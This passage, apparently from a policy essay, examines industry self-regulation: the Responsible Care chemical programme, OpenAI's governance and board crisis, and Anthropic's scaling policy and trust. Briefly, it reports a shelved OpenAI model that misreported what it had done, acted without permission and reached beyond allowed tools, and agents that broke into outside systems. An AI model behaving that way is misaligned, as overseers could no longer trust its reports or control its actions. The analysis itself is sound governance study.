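
King and Lenox were more confident that the programme had not helped than that it had done harm. When they looked only at how companies changed after joining or leaving, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. Their models also explained little of the variation in how fast companies improved, partly because emissions tend to fall suddenly when a plant installs new equipment.

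Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, addressed a weakness in the earlier work. If companies whose pollution was especially hard to reduce were more likely to join, members would improve slowly even if the programme was helping them. King and Lenox had partly dealt with this by comparing companies before and after joining, but their comparison relied on the few that had changed status.

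Gamper-Rabindran and Finger therefore looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were studying. In an example from an early draft of their paper, local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey. Joining Responsible Care now costs Dow less, since it has to do some of the work anyway, and if it joins, its plant in Louisiana becomes a member too. But pressure in New Jersey does not directly change what the Louisiana plant emits. If plants that became members for reasons like this polluted more than similar plants outside the programme, membership itself was probably the cause.

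Their final sample covered 3,278 plants and 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9%. Pollution across the sample was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase offset nearly four years of reductions.

The method assumes that Dow did not use lessons from New Jersey to clean up Louisiana. If it did, the estimate would probably make the programme look better than it was. A bigger reason for caution is that the early draft, which used a smaller sample, mostly found no effect and found an increase only in some versions of the analysis. The conclusion that membership did not reduce pollution is therefore fairly safe, but the 15.9% figure is less reliable.

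The evidence for adverse selection is mixed. Members were dirtier from the start, but the first participants already belonged to the trade association, so they had not joined it to get the label. Companies that joined between 1991 and 1996 provide a better test. They were also dirtier than companies that stayed out, which fits adverse selection, but so were the companies that left. King and Lenox saw no sign that dirty companies were rushing to join or that clean ones were leaving to protect their reputations.

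Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's result is consistent with moral hazard, since they tried to remove the effect of which companies joined. But they measured only emissions, which don't reveal companies' motives. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may instead have drawn attention to the companies outside it, which then cleaned up faster. Members would then look worse by comparison even if they had not relaxed their efforts. Moral hazard in a weaker sense still seems likely, because members had promised to do better and mostly carried on as before.

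### Fewer accidents

The same two economists found a much better result for safety in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013). They studied 2,963 plants belonging to 1,867 companies from 1988 to 2001, and counted accidents that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. They estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69.3%.

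This estimate depends heavily on the statistical correction. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's slides, *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, show that members had more accidents than non-members, 1.59 a year per 100 plants against 1.12. The economists concluded that without the programme members would have had 4.31, nearly four times the non-members' rate. That is possible, since members ran larger and dirtier plants, but such a large difference needs strong evidence. The result was significant only at the 10% level, a looser standard than usual, and there was no significant effect on fatal accidents. When the economists instead matched members with similar non-members, the estimated benefit shrank to 0.66 accidents per 100 plants.

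Any benefit may also have been temporary. Li and colleagues applied a similar method to the years 1995 to 2010 and found no significant reduction. They suggest that the programme helped only at first, or that the rest of the industry caught up.

Even so, a voluntary programme could plausibly do more for safety than for pollution. An explosion damages a company's own plant and raises its insurance and legal costs. Managers can prevent many accidents by being more careful, and workers have good reason to help. Chief executives in Responsible Care had to sign safety reports and face their peers at regional meetings, which may well have focused their attention. Cutting pollution, however, often requires expensive new equipment, and several of the chemicals in the federal database were legal to emit, so a company might gain nothing by cutting them.

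AI companies face similar incentives. A developer has good commercial reasons to stop its model from deleting customers' files, but weaker ones to stop it from helping a stranger write convincing scams. Self-governance is likely to work better for the first problem than the second.

### Outside auditors arrive

In 2002 the American Chemistry Council decided to require certification by outside auditors. Part of the reason was that government rules by then covered 75% of the programme's original activities, up from 13% in 1988, according to a 2013 draft of Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado's study of certification. Companies were losing interest in a label that meant little more than obeying the law.

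Certification became compulsory in 2005, and all members had to complete the first round by the end of 2007. Members must renew their certification every three years. Auditors visit a company's headquarters and some of its plants. *Responsible Care® and the American Chemistry Council*, a page by the member company Kuraray, puts the requirement at 30% of the company's American sites in each cycle.

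Two studies have tested whether outside audits helped, by comparing changes at members' plants after 2005 with changes at non-members' plants over the same period. This removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as a recession. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) covered 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) covered 1,136 facilities over the same years and found no significant effect on accidents, though serious accidents are rare, so it could have missed a modest benefit.

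King was more optimistic. In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, he says the industry at first resisted his and Lenox's findings, then changed the programme's leadership and set up outside verification and a way to discipline members. He thought the changes had helped, and cited research showing that members had become more likely to have management systems that reduced toxic waste. But that research appeared in 2005, the year certification became compulsory, so it could not have measured its effects.

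The auditors' task may explain the disappointing results. They check that a company has a system for setting environmental goals and reviewing its progress, but they do not set limits on its pollution. A company can review its emissions thoroughly and still choose not to cut them. The White House accord of 2026 carries a similar risk, because its outside auditors are to test AI companies' internal controls. A developer could pass the audit and still release a dangerous model if its controls leave that decision to an executive who wants to launch it.

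### The industry's reply

The industry has mostly replied that its critics are studying an old version of the programme. When Lenox presented further research in 2002, Terry Yosie of the American Chemistry Council said the association had replaced the old codes with a modern management system. He added that the United Nations summit in Johannesburg that year had recognised Responsible Care, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). This was a fair reply to criticism of the original design, but later studies also cover the redesigned programme.

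The American Chemistry Council now cites its members' results as evidence that the programme works. Its *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers 2026* (2026) lists a third straight year of record-low employee injury rates, a 24% fall in the most serious process safety events since 2017, and more than 2,000 outside audits since 2004. The improvements are real, but these figures do not show that the programme caused them. Toxicity-weighted emissions from the whole American industry fell by nearly half over the period King and Lenox studied, and members did no better than non-members.

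A comparison with non-members would be more persuasive. 3E's *The American Chemistry Council Reports Banner Year for Responsible Care Program*, an article on a compliance company's website, says that members are three times safer than other chemical companies. But a raw comparison like this can mislead because members are usually larger and may make different products. In Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's data, members had worse raw figures than non-members.

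The evidence from Canada is somewhat better. Its chemical industry association introduced outside verification in 1994, long before the American association required it. Members cut their total emissions, excluding carbon dioxide, by 63% between 1992 and 1999 while producing more. Moffet and colleagues caution that reporting laws and government programmes contributed to the cuts, but the members and outsiders they consulted agreed that Responsible Care had helped make every company cut emissions, not just the leaders.

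The American programme does seem to have protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King, in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (2008), found that an accident at one chemical company did more harm to the others after a major crisis than before it, and that this harm shrank once the industry had set up Responsible Care. So the programme may have worked quite well for its members while doing little about pollution. King and Lenox explain how this can happen by comparing the industry with fishing. Overfishing depletes the stock whatever people think of the fishers, but a trade association can improve chemical companies' reputation by changing what people believe.

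### Why nuclear operators went further

Nuclear operators and chemical companies both organised after a disaster, but INPO, the nuclear operators' institute, had far fewer companies to organise and included them all. Only 130 of the roughly 1,500 chemical companies in King and Lenox's sample took part in Responsible Care in 1990. A chemical company that objected to stricter rules could leave the programme and operate outside it, as most companies in the sample did.

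INPO's inspectors also learned far more about each plant than chemical companies learned from each other's self-assessments. The public was better informed about the chemical industry, though, because the federal database listed emissions from members and non-members alike, while INPO kept its grades secret. Economists used that data to show that Responsible Care was not reducing pollution, but they first had to adjust for size, sector and toxicity, which few neighbours or customers could have done. AI developers have no equivalent duty to report comparable figures, so a similar failure in AI could go unnoticed for much longer.

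Expulsion from INPO would have seriously harmed a nuclear operator, because its insurer relied on INPO's assessments. A chemical company that left its association lost a label and some help with lobbying, but could go on making chemicals. The association also had reasons to keep bad members. Moffet and colleagues explain that an expelled company can still embarrass the industry, while the other members lose their influence over it. They mention only one company that the Canadian association asked to leave, for neglecting its duties to the public.

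Expulsion can work when membership is worth more. The chemical distributors' association, which represents companies that buy chemicals from manufacturers and resell them, made outside audits compulsory in 1998 and expelled nine companies that refused. Manufacturers had been demanding to inspect their distributors, so a distributor that passed the association's audit could more easily keep its suppliers. Nash concludes that codes may work best when large, well-known companies enforce them on the businesses they trade with. Big customers could put similar pressure on AI developers if they could switch to other developers.

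Finally, INPO had the backing of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which King and Lenox call a "regulatory gorilla in the closet", a phrase they take from Joseph Rees. Federal agencies regulated chemical plants too, but Responsible Care asked companies to go beyond the law. If a member obeyed the law but broke its Responsible Care commitments, the association had no regulator to help enforce them.

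## OpenAI's charter and nonprofit board

The chemical companies in Responsible Care kept their ordinary boards and shareholders and promised to behave better. OpenAI's founders went further and tried to design an organisation in which profit could not be the deciding factor. They built it in stages between 2015 and 2019. In November 2023 the board used its greatest power and dismissed the chief executive, but it had to take him back within days.

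### The nonprofit, the Charter and the profit cap

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself as a nonprofit whose founders wanted to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". A nonprofit has no shareholders, so nobody could press OpenAI to launch a product to lift the share price. Sam Altman and Elon Musk were the co-chairs. Backers committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the first few years.

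A nonprofit can still race to build AI, out of ambition or because its leaders think their rivals are reckless. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and start assisting it if the rival came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the rival would succeed within two years. OpenAI left the details to "case-by-case agreements".

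In its charter, OpenAI pledges to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival that comes close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. If only two labs are racing, this neatly avoids the free-rider problem, because the race ends when the lab that is behind joins the leader. It works less well with several labs, since helping one leaves the others racing. OpenAI would also decide for itself whether a rival was close and whether it cared enough about safety to deserve help. A company that wanted to keep competing could easily find fault with its rival's values.

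In the Charter, OpenAI also accepted a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity. A fiduciary duty is an obligation to put someone else's interests ahead of one's own. The directors of an ordinary company owe this duty to the company and its shareholders.

By then the founders had decided they could not compete without investors. According to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), Musk wanted control of the planned for-profit arm, the other founders refused, and he left the board in 2018. In March 2019, OpenAI announced a subsidiary that could raise the billions of dollars OpenAI expected to need for computing power and staff (OpenAI, 2019).

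To protect its mission, OpenAI put the subsidiary under the control of the nonprofit's board. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake, and those who did could not vote when the investors' interests might conflict with the mission. The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Investors and employees had to sign agreements accepting that the Charter took priority over profit, even if this cost them their whole stake, and OpenAI put this warning in a big purple box at the start of the paperwork.

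The profit cap did little to reduce everyday commercial pressure. Someone who invested $10 million could receive up to $1 billion, and until then had as much reason as any other shareholder to want higher profits. The cap would matter only if OpenAI became extremely valuable, but that was the situation its founders were worried about. OpenAI explained in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that it did not want an incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk releasing something catastrophically dangerous.

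### Five days in November 2023

By November 2023 the board had six members. Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever were co-founders who worked at OpenAI, and Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo were outsiders. On November 17, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as chair.

The only reason the board gave in the statement that OpenAI (2023) published that day was that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which made it harder for the directors to do their job. They gave no examples and did not mention an unsafe model. Still, a lack of candour could be a safety problem in itself, because a part-time board learns most of what it knows about a company from the people who run it.

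More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back. Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss him, signed it too. Employees had agreed that the mission came before their money, but this didn't help the board because the agreement did not require them to stay.

The board also could not keep the support of the interim chief executives it appointed to replace Altman. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that the first, Mira Murati, pushed for Altman's return. Her successor, Emmett Shear, threatened to resign unless the directors gave him evidence of wrongdoing by Altman.

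Microsoft had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI and supplied its computing power, but it had no seat on the board and so no vote on Altman's dismissal. It offered jobs to Altman, Brockman and any employees who wanted to follow them. The offer made the threat in the letter credible. It also protected Microsoft, which would have either a stake in a working OpenAI or much of OpenAI's staff.

Obsolete's *Four Predictions About OpenAI's Plans To Retain Nonprofit Control* reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Toner that she had violated her duties by voting for the dismissal. But Toner's duty was to humanity, as OpenAI had told its investors. Kwon might have been right at an ordinary company, because the directors had put a very valuable business at risk.

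On November 21, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor and Larry Summers joined, with Taylor as chair. Altman rejoined the board later.

### Did money defeat the board, or did the board defeat itself?

Toner and McCauley later argued that the profit motive had overwhelmed the board. Caputo, a legal researcher at Oxford, broadly agrees in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (2024). Caputo cites the Harvard law professor Roberto Tallarita, who doubted that unusual corporate structures could restrain the profit motive, and thinks the crisis supported Tallarita's view. The directors had the legal right to dismiss Altman, but employees with valuable equity and a partner with billions at stake could make the company worthless without him.

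Others blame the board. *OpenAI's Crisis Is Yet Another Wake-Up Call*, an article from the business school INSEAD, describes a board with limited experience that had not replaced three departed members and had too few people who understood a partner as large as Microsoft. It also puts much of the responsibility on the founders, who probably chose the board and gave it an almost impossible job. The board had to run a charity and a business at once, settle quarrels between founders, and decide when a rival was close enough to AGI to deserve OpenAI's help. The article argues that no six people could decide how fast such a technology should develop, and that governments or the industry as a whole should decide instead.

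The board explained itself badly. If it could not satisfy Shear, the chief executive it had chosen, it had little hope of satisfying 700 employees. A detailed explanation might have kept some of the staff on its side, or at least made them hesitate.

But better directors would have faced the same problem. The founders had protected the board from investors' votes, but investors didn't need votes because OpenAI's value lay mostly in its staff and its access to computing power, and the board could not stop either from moving to Microsoft. Money put the board in danger of losing, and its own clumsiness probably made the loss so quick and complete.

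Safety-minded researchers had reason to feel less secure afterwards. Sutskever and Jan Leike left in the following months, warning that OpenAI was pursuing growth at the expense of safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake*. Caputo writes that almost half of the company's safety researchers had left by October 2024.

### The 2025 restructuring

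OpenAI next tried to remove the nonprofit from control of the business. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, began reviewing the plan in October 2024. She had authority because OpenAI is a Delaware nonprofit and the state's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, in this case all of humanity. After she and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, intervened, OpenAI agreed to leave the nonprofit in charge.

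In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter. Its directors must consider that purpose and the people the company affects, as well as shareholders' returns. Delaware law lets shareholders, but not the general public, sue if the directors ignore this duty. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the corporation's directors and can replace them at any time. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the foundation received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion, while Microsoft held roughly 27% and employees and other investors held the rest.

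| | From 2019 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Capped, at 100 times the investment for the first round | No cap |
| The nonprofit's financial interest | Everything above the caps | 26% of the shares, and more if the price rises over tenfold after 15 years |
| The directors' duty | The mission comes before profit | Only the mission counts on safety and security; shareholders' interests can also count elsewhere |
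| Who controls the business | The nonprofit's board | The nonprofit's board, through special shares |
| Outside enforcement | State charity law | State charity law and commitments to two attorneys general |

OpenAI defends the change by arguing that it needed to raise money and that the mission benefits when the company does well. In *Built to benefit everyone*, Taylor (2025) pointed out that a more valuable business would give the Foundation more to spend, starting with $25 billion for health research and for making society more resilient to AI. This is a real benefit, but it also gives the nonprofit a reason to want growth. The nonprofit used to be entitled to any returns above what investors were allowed to keep, but now its wealth rises and falls with theirs.

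Before the terms were final, the campaigners at Not For Private Gain warned that OpenAI might lose its rule putting the mission ahead of profit. The attorneys general kept the rule for safety and security issues, where it matters most. But it will be hard to prove that a director broke it, because a director who wants to launch a model can always argue that releasing it will benefit humanity.

### What the foundation and the states can enforce

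The most useful power belongs to the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, the committee can halt a release even when the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. The corporation also had to sign a contract that effectively requires it to get the committee's approval for its actions on safety and security. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the Foundation's board, but he can observe the corporation's board meetings and see the information its directors receive.

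All the other members of the Foundation's board, including Altman, initially also sat on the corporation's board. OpenAI agreed to move one more director off the corporation's board within a year. The overlap makes coordination easier, but it means most of the people who are supposed to overrule the business also help run it.

California's attorney general can enforce the agreement in a San Francisco court, and OpenAI cannot end it without the state's consent. Senior people from the corporation must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter. OpenAI must give at least 21 days' notice before the Foundation agrees to hand over control, change the corporation's mission or move either headquarters out of California. The state can hire experts to examine such a proposal at the Foundation's expense.

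These powers protect OpenAI's structure better than they protect the public from a particular model. Neither state gained the right to approve or block a release. If the safety committee allowed a dangerous model to be released, an attorney general could go to court, probably after the launch, and try to show that OpenAI had broken its commitments. The Foundation can also give up its special shares, and advance notice would not automatically stop it.

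The nonprofit's board tried to impose its values on the business in 2023, and the safety committee has since asked for delays, as Kolter testified. Robert Weissman, of the consumer group Public Citizen, therefore went too far when he told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control was "illusory" because there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values. But nobody outside OpenAI has seen the committee block a launch that the company's leaders were determined to go ahead with.

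The California agreement requires the corporation to publish the Charter, which includes the stop-and-assist commitment. The Delaware commitments go further and require it to use the Charter's principles in carrying out the mission. However, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April 2026, sets out new principles that do not mention stopping to help a rival. Altman wrote only that OpenAI might need to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further".

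Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, took this omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside. That may be too quick, since Altman did not withdraw the Charter, although OpenAI could leave the promise on its website without still planning to keep it. Altman also did not explain the omission, even though he promised in the same document to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change.

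*The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares the descriptions of OpenAI's purpose in the nonprofit's tax filings and finds that the 2024 version no longer mentions safety. The attorneys general partly made up for this by writing safety into their own terms.

### Musk's lawsuit

Musk tried to enforce the original mission by suing in 2024. He accused Altman and Brockman of breaching a charitable trust, which roughly means diverting money from the charitable purpose it was given for. He had donated $38 million to OpenAI. He asked the court to remove both men, dismantle the for-profit business and make OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to the nonprofit.

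OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had attached no conditions to his donations and had supported creating a for-profit arm. They called the suit an attempt to sabotage a competitor of xAI, the AI company Musk now owned.

The court never decided whether Musk's allegations were true. In May 2026, after a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that he had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case. Musk had three years to sue from the time he knew of a breach. Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* explains that he dated the breach to Microsoft's investment in 2023, whereas OpenAI pointed to the for-profit arm it had openly created in 2019. Musk's lawyer promised an appeal. Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026)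 reports that the judge thought an appeal might be difficult, because whether Musk sued in time was a question of fact and substantial evidence supported the jury's finding.

The verdict therefore shows how difficult it is for a donor to enforce a nonprofit's mission, but not that OpenAI followed its own. OpenAI changed gradually over several years, and a donor who waited to see where the changes were leading could run out of time to sue. That leaves the attorneys general as the most plausible outside enforcers.

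### What OpenAI did in 2026

The best evidence that OpenAI's internal checks can work is its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. The company gave up a valuable model that was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reports that the model was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done, that it went ahead without asking permission, and that it sometimes turned to outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

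Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had "an extremely high bar in terms of safety and alignment". A week earlier, OpenAI had also paused training of its most advanced models until it was confident it had additional safeguards, according to *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026). Pausing training is a stronger step than delaying a launch, because a model can do damage inside the company that is training it.

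These decisions deserve credit, but they were not the hardest test of self-governance. Customers don't want an agent that lies about whether it has finished the job, so caution was roughly in line with commercial interest. OpenAI was also under heavy pressure after its agents had broken into outside systems, and it announced the decision the day before AI executives met Trump at the White House. A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that was dangerous mainly to other people.

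Altman's decision to postpone OpenAI's stock market listing on safety grounds is weaker evidence. Public shareholders might have added to the pressure for growth, so the delay could help. But Basu reports that OpenAI was seeking private investment at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion, so it could wait without running short of money.

In February of the same year, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "High" for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks AI companies' safety promises, objected to the launch, and Gallagher sets out its case in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The group argues that under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, meaning precautions in case the model acted against its developers' intentions. OpenAI acknowledged deep in its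 safety report that its measures might not appear to meet the framework's standard.

OpenAI answered that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and that it had intended these safeguards only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods, which it did not think GPT-5.3-Codex could do. But OpenAI also said it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy, so on its reading the safeguards might not apply when they are needed. Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the original wording was clear.

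OpenAI wrote the rule, interpreted it and decided that it had complied, and nobody outside the company had the authority to settle the argument before the launch.

The *New York Times* report that safety warnings were dismissed before the hacking incidents is potentially more serious. The day before the report was published, Jain had said that OpenAI wanted its models to be safe during testing as well as after release, and the failures had happened during testing. A large company receives many warnings and can't act on all of them, so it matters how specific these were and who heard them. But if executives can set aside a warning without the board learning of it, the safety committee's power to halt a release is much less useful.

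### Could a company have its own independent agency?

Caputo's proposal is aimed at this problem. The US Congress protected some agencies from the president so they could make unpopular decisions. The governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, serve staggered 14-year terms, and the president can remove them only for good cause. The bank also pays its costs from interest on the securities it owns, so it doesn't have to ask Congress for money. Without such protections, a president could push it to stimulate the economy before every election.

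OpenAI's internal overseers had nothing similar when Caputo wrote in October 2024. The Preparedness Team tested models for dangerous capabilities and reported to the Safety Advisory Group, which decided whether to send a case to the company's leaders and the board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, and they rotated every year. Nothing in the framework protected them from removal. If the group decided a danger wasn't real, it could recommend no action. The board was supposed to restrain the chief executive, but it relied for its information on people he had chosen.

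Caputo would have the board approve the group's members and protect them from dismissal. The members would report directly to the board, and the company would set aside funding for them that did not depend on its growth. Caputo accepts that this would slow decisions and use resources that could go into beneficial products, and notes that American courts have become more hostile to independent agencies for similar reasons. He thinks the case for independence is stronger inside an AI company, because an elected government is supposed to serve the public, while a company also has to make money.

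This is a sensible and fairly cheap reform. A protected safety group could have taken warnings straight to the board, and could have ruled on the framework's wording before GPT-5.3-Codex came out. But its members would not be fully independent. Even with a secure salary, those who own shares in the company would still have an interest in its success, and members may want to work for one of its rivals later.

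It also would not have saved the board in 2023. Employees and investors who can force out the directors can also force out a committee that relies on the directors for protection. The Federal Reserve's independence rests on a law that the president can't change alone, whereas a company can rewrite its own policy. OpenAI's agreement with California suggests a partial answer, since the company must notify the attorney general before materially changing the safety committee's authority. The state could ask for the same protection for the Safety Advisory Group. Even with that protection, Caputo wants outside regulation as well.

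Owners also have to agree to give up some control, and Google DeepMind's history suggests that they may refuse. After Google bought DeepMind in 2014, the laboratory's founders spent years asking for a separate legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's, because they thought no single corporation should control the powerful AI they hoped to build. In May 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Google had ended the talks without granting it. Two years later Google merged DeepMind with its other main AI laboratory. DeepMind's founders had little bargaining power, since Google already owned the laboratory and paid its bills. OpenAI's founders wrote their rules before they took investors' money, so the attorneys general could defend those rules when the company tried to drop them.

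## Anthropic's safety policy, trust and slowdown

Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, tried two other ways of binding a company. In 2023 Anthropic published a policy on when it would stop training more powerful models. It also gave a group of people with no financial stake in the company growing power to choose its directors. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop, but it still slowed down that November.

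### The promise to pause

Anthropic structured its Responsible Scaling Policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the numbered biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Both systems match precautions to risk, as the biologists at Asilomar had done.

Anthropic would test each new model for dangerous abilities, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. If a model crossed a capability threshold, Anthropic had to have matching safeguards ready. At ASL-3, these were filters and monitoring to stop customers from misusing the model, and tighter security to stop anyone from stealing its weights. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to wait. The original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" whenever its safety procedures could not keep up.

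This was much firmer than the wording of most developers, who write that they "may consider" pausing. It allowed an exception for an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent, but not for ordinary competition.

Anthropic first applied the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It did so as a precaution, because it could no longer rule out that the model could help a novice make a chemical or biological weapon, though its tests had not shown this. This was a cautious reading of its own rule, but the rule was easy to follow in this case because the safeguards were ready and the launch went ahead.

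### Why Anthropic dropped it

Version 3.0 of the policy took effect on February 24, 2026. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the old policy set out the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable at each capability level and committed Anthropic to pausing if it could not meet them. The new policy has no automatic pause. Anthropic promised to delay development only if its leaders judged both that it was ahead in the race and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. AI Coachella Valley's *Anthropic Drops Hard Safety Pledge* (2026) reports that the company also promised to publish plans for improving safety, release a risk report every three to six months, and match or exceed its competitors' efforts.

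Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that promising to stop unilaterally no longer made sense given the competition. Firstpost reports that the company gave Business Insider a similar explanation, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic argued in the policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the careless developers would set the pace, and this "could result in a world that is less safe" (quoted in Mentat's *The pause Anthropic deleted*, 2026).

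This is the free-rider problem again, and the argument is partly reasonable. But Anthropic also had rivals in 2023, when it made the promise. It hoped that other developers and governments would follow, and some did. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their own frameworks, and California and New York put the idea into law. Mowshowitz credits the policy with this in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, but also lists disappointments. Experts still disagreed about how dangerous particular models were, especially in biology, and governments had moved very slowly.

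Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has basically given up on hard commitments and will now release a model whenever it finds its own arguments for release reasonable. He adds that the company had already changed some of the old requirements when they became inconvenient. Anthropic has kept revising the policy since, and had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) by July 8.

The critics are right that a promise to pause is most useful when pausing would hurt the company, and that Anthropic withdrew its promise because pausing had become too damaging. Outsiders could at least have checked whether the safeguards required by the old rule were in place, but they can't easily check whether Anthropic's leaders sincerely believe they are ahead. Still, a company that expects to break a promise does better to withdraw it openly than to leave it on its website, and the new risk reports have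 given outsiders claims they can dispute.

### A threshold for AI that builds AI

The most important dispute so far is about AI that speeds up AI research. If each generation of models helps to build the next one faster, a process called recursive self-improvement, safety work may not keep up. Anthropic's policy therefore includes an early-warning threshold for a dramatic acceleration of research, and much of the dispute is about whether AI has doubled the pace of the company's progress.

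In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk that Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, would lead to catastrophe by automating research. It asked METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, to review the argument. METR (2026) replied that the report did not adequately support its conclusion.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of Anthropic's August report with a less definite private version that METR also saw. The public version described a significant speed-up from AI, but less than a doubling. The private version gave a central estimate of just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but also called it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated that one of the company's own indicators implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would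 have been more informative than "less than two".

In November, METR published *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, went further and wrote that the threshold seemed to have been crossed already, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026).

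Anthropic wrote the threshold, measured its own models against it and announced that they fell just short. An outside reviewer with access to the private figures doubted this but could not overrule the company. Crossing a threshold without the right safeguards would have led to a pause under the original policy, but now it mostly means that Anthropic must make a better argument in its next report.

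Without the review, though, the public would have known only that the speed-up was less than two. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial as a measurement, and a company under commercial pressure will tend to settle such close calls in its own favour.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's other safeguard, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, is meant to influence who makes these decisions. When Anthropic described the trust in September 2023, it had five trustees, none of whom could have a financial interest in the company. They were Neil Buddy Shah of the Clinton Health Access Initiative, Kanika Bahl of the development charity Evidence Action, Zach Robinson of the charity group Effective Ventures, Jason Matheny of the research institute RAND, and Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, which studies AI safety. Matheny and Christiano left within a year. Richard Fontaine, who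 runs the defence think tank Center for a New American Security, joined in 2025. The trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

The trust holds a special class of shares that pays nothing but lets it elect and remove directors. At first it could elect one director. That number was to grow to a majority of the board as time passed and Anthropic raised more money, within four years at the latest. The trustees' choices have included Jay Kreps, a software executive, and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix.

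This design avoids one weakness of OpenAI's early board, whose outside directors had to supervise the business themselves. Anthropic's trustees only have to choose good directors, but they then depend on those directors to act as the trustees hoped. Under earlier versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, the board approved changes after consulting the trust, so the trustees could comment on a change but not block it.

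Shareholders can also change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent if a large enough supermajority agrees. Anthropic defended this as a failsafe in case the trustees proved incompetent or the experiment went wrong. It said the required majority would rise as the trust gained power, but did not publish the percentages in its announcement. The trust would be much stronger if changing its powers took 90% of shareholders rather than 60%.

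Anthropic listed its shares on the stock market on November 19, 2026. Selling ordinary shares does not in itself remove a right that belongs to a special class of shares, but the company's owners now include many people who bought shares for the return and never met the founders. They can see every day, in the share price, what caution costs them. On the other hand, American securities rules require listed companies to file their charters publicly, so outsiders can read the terms on which shareholders may change them.

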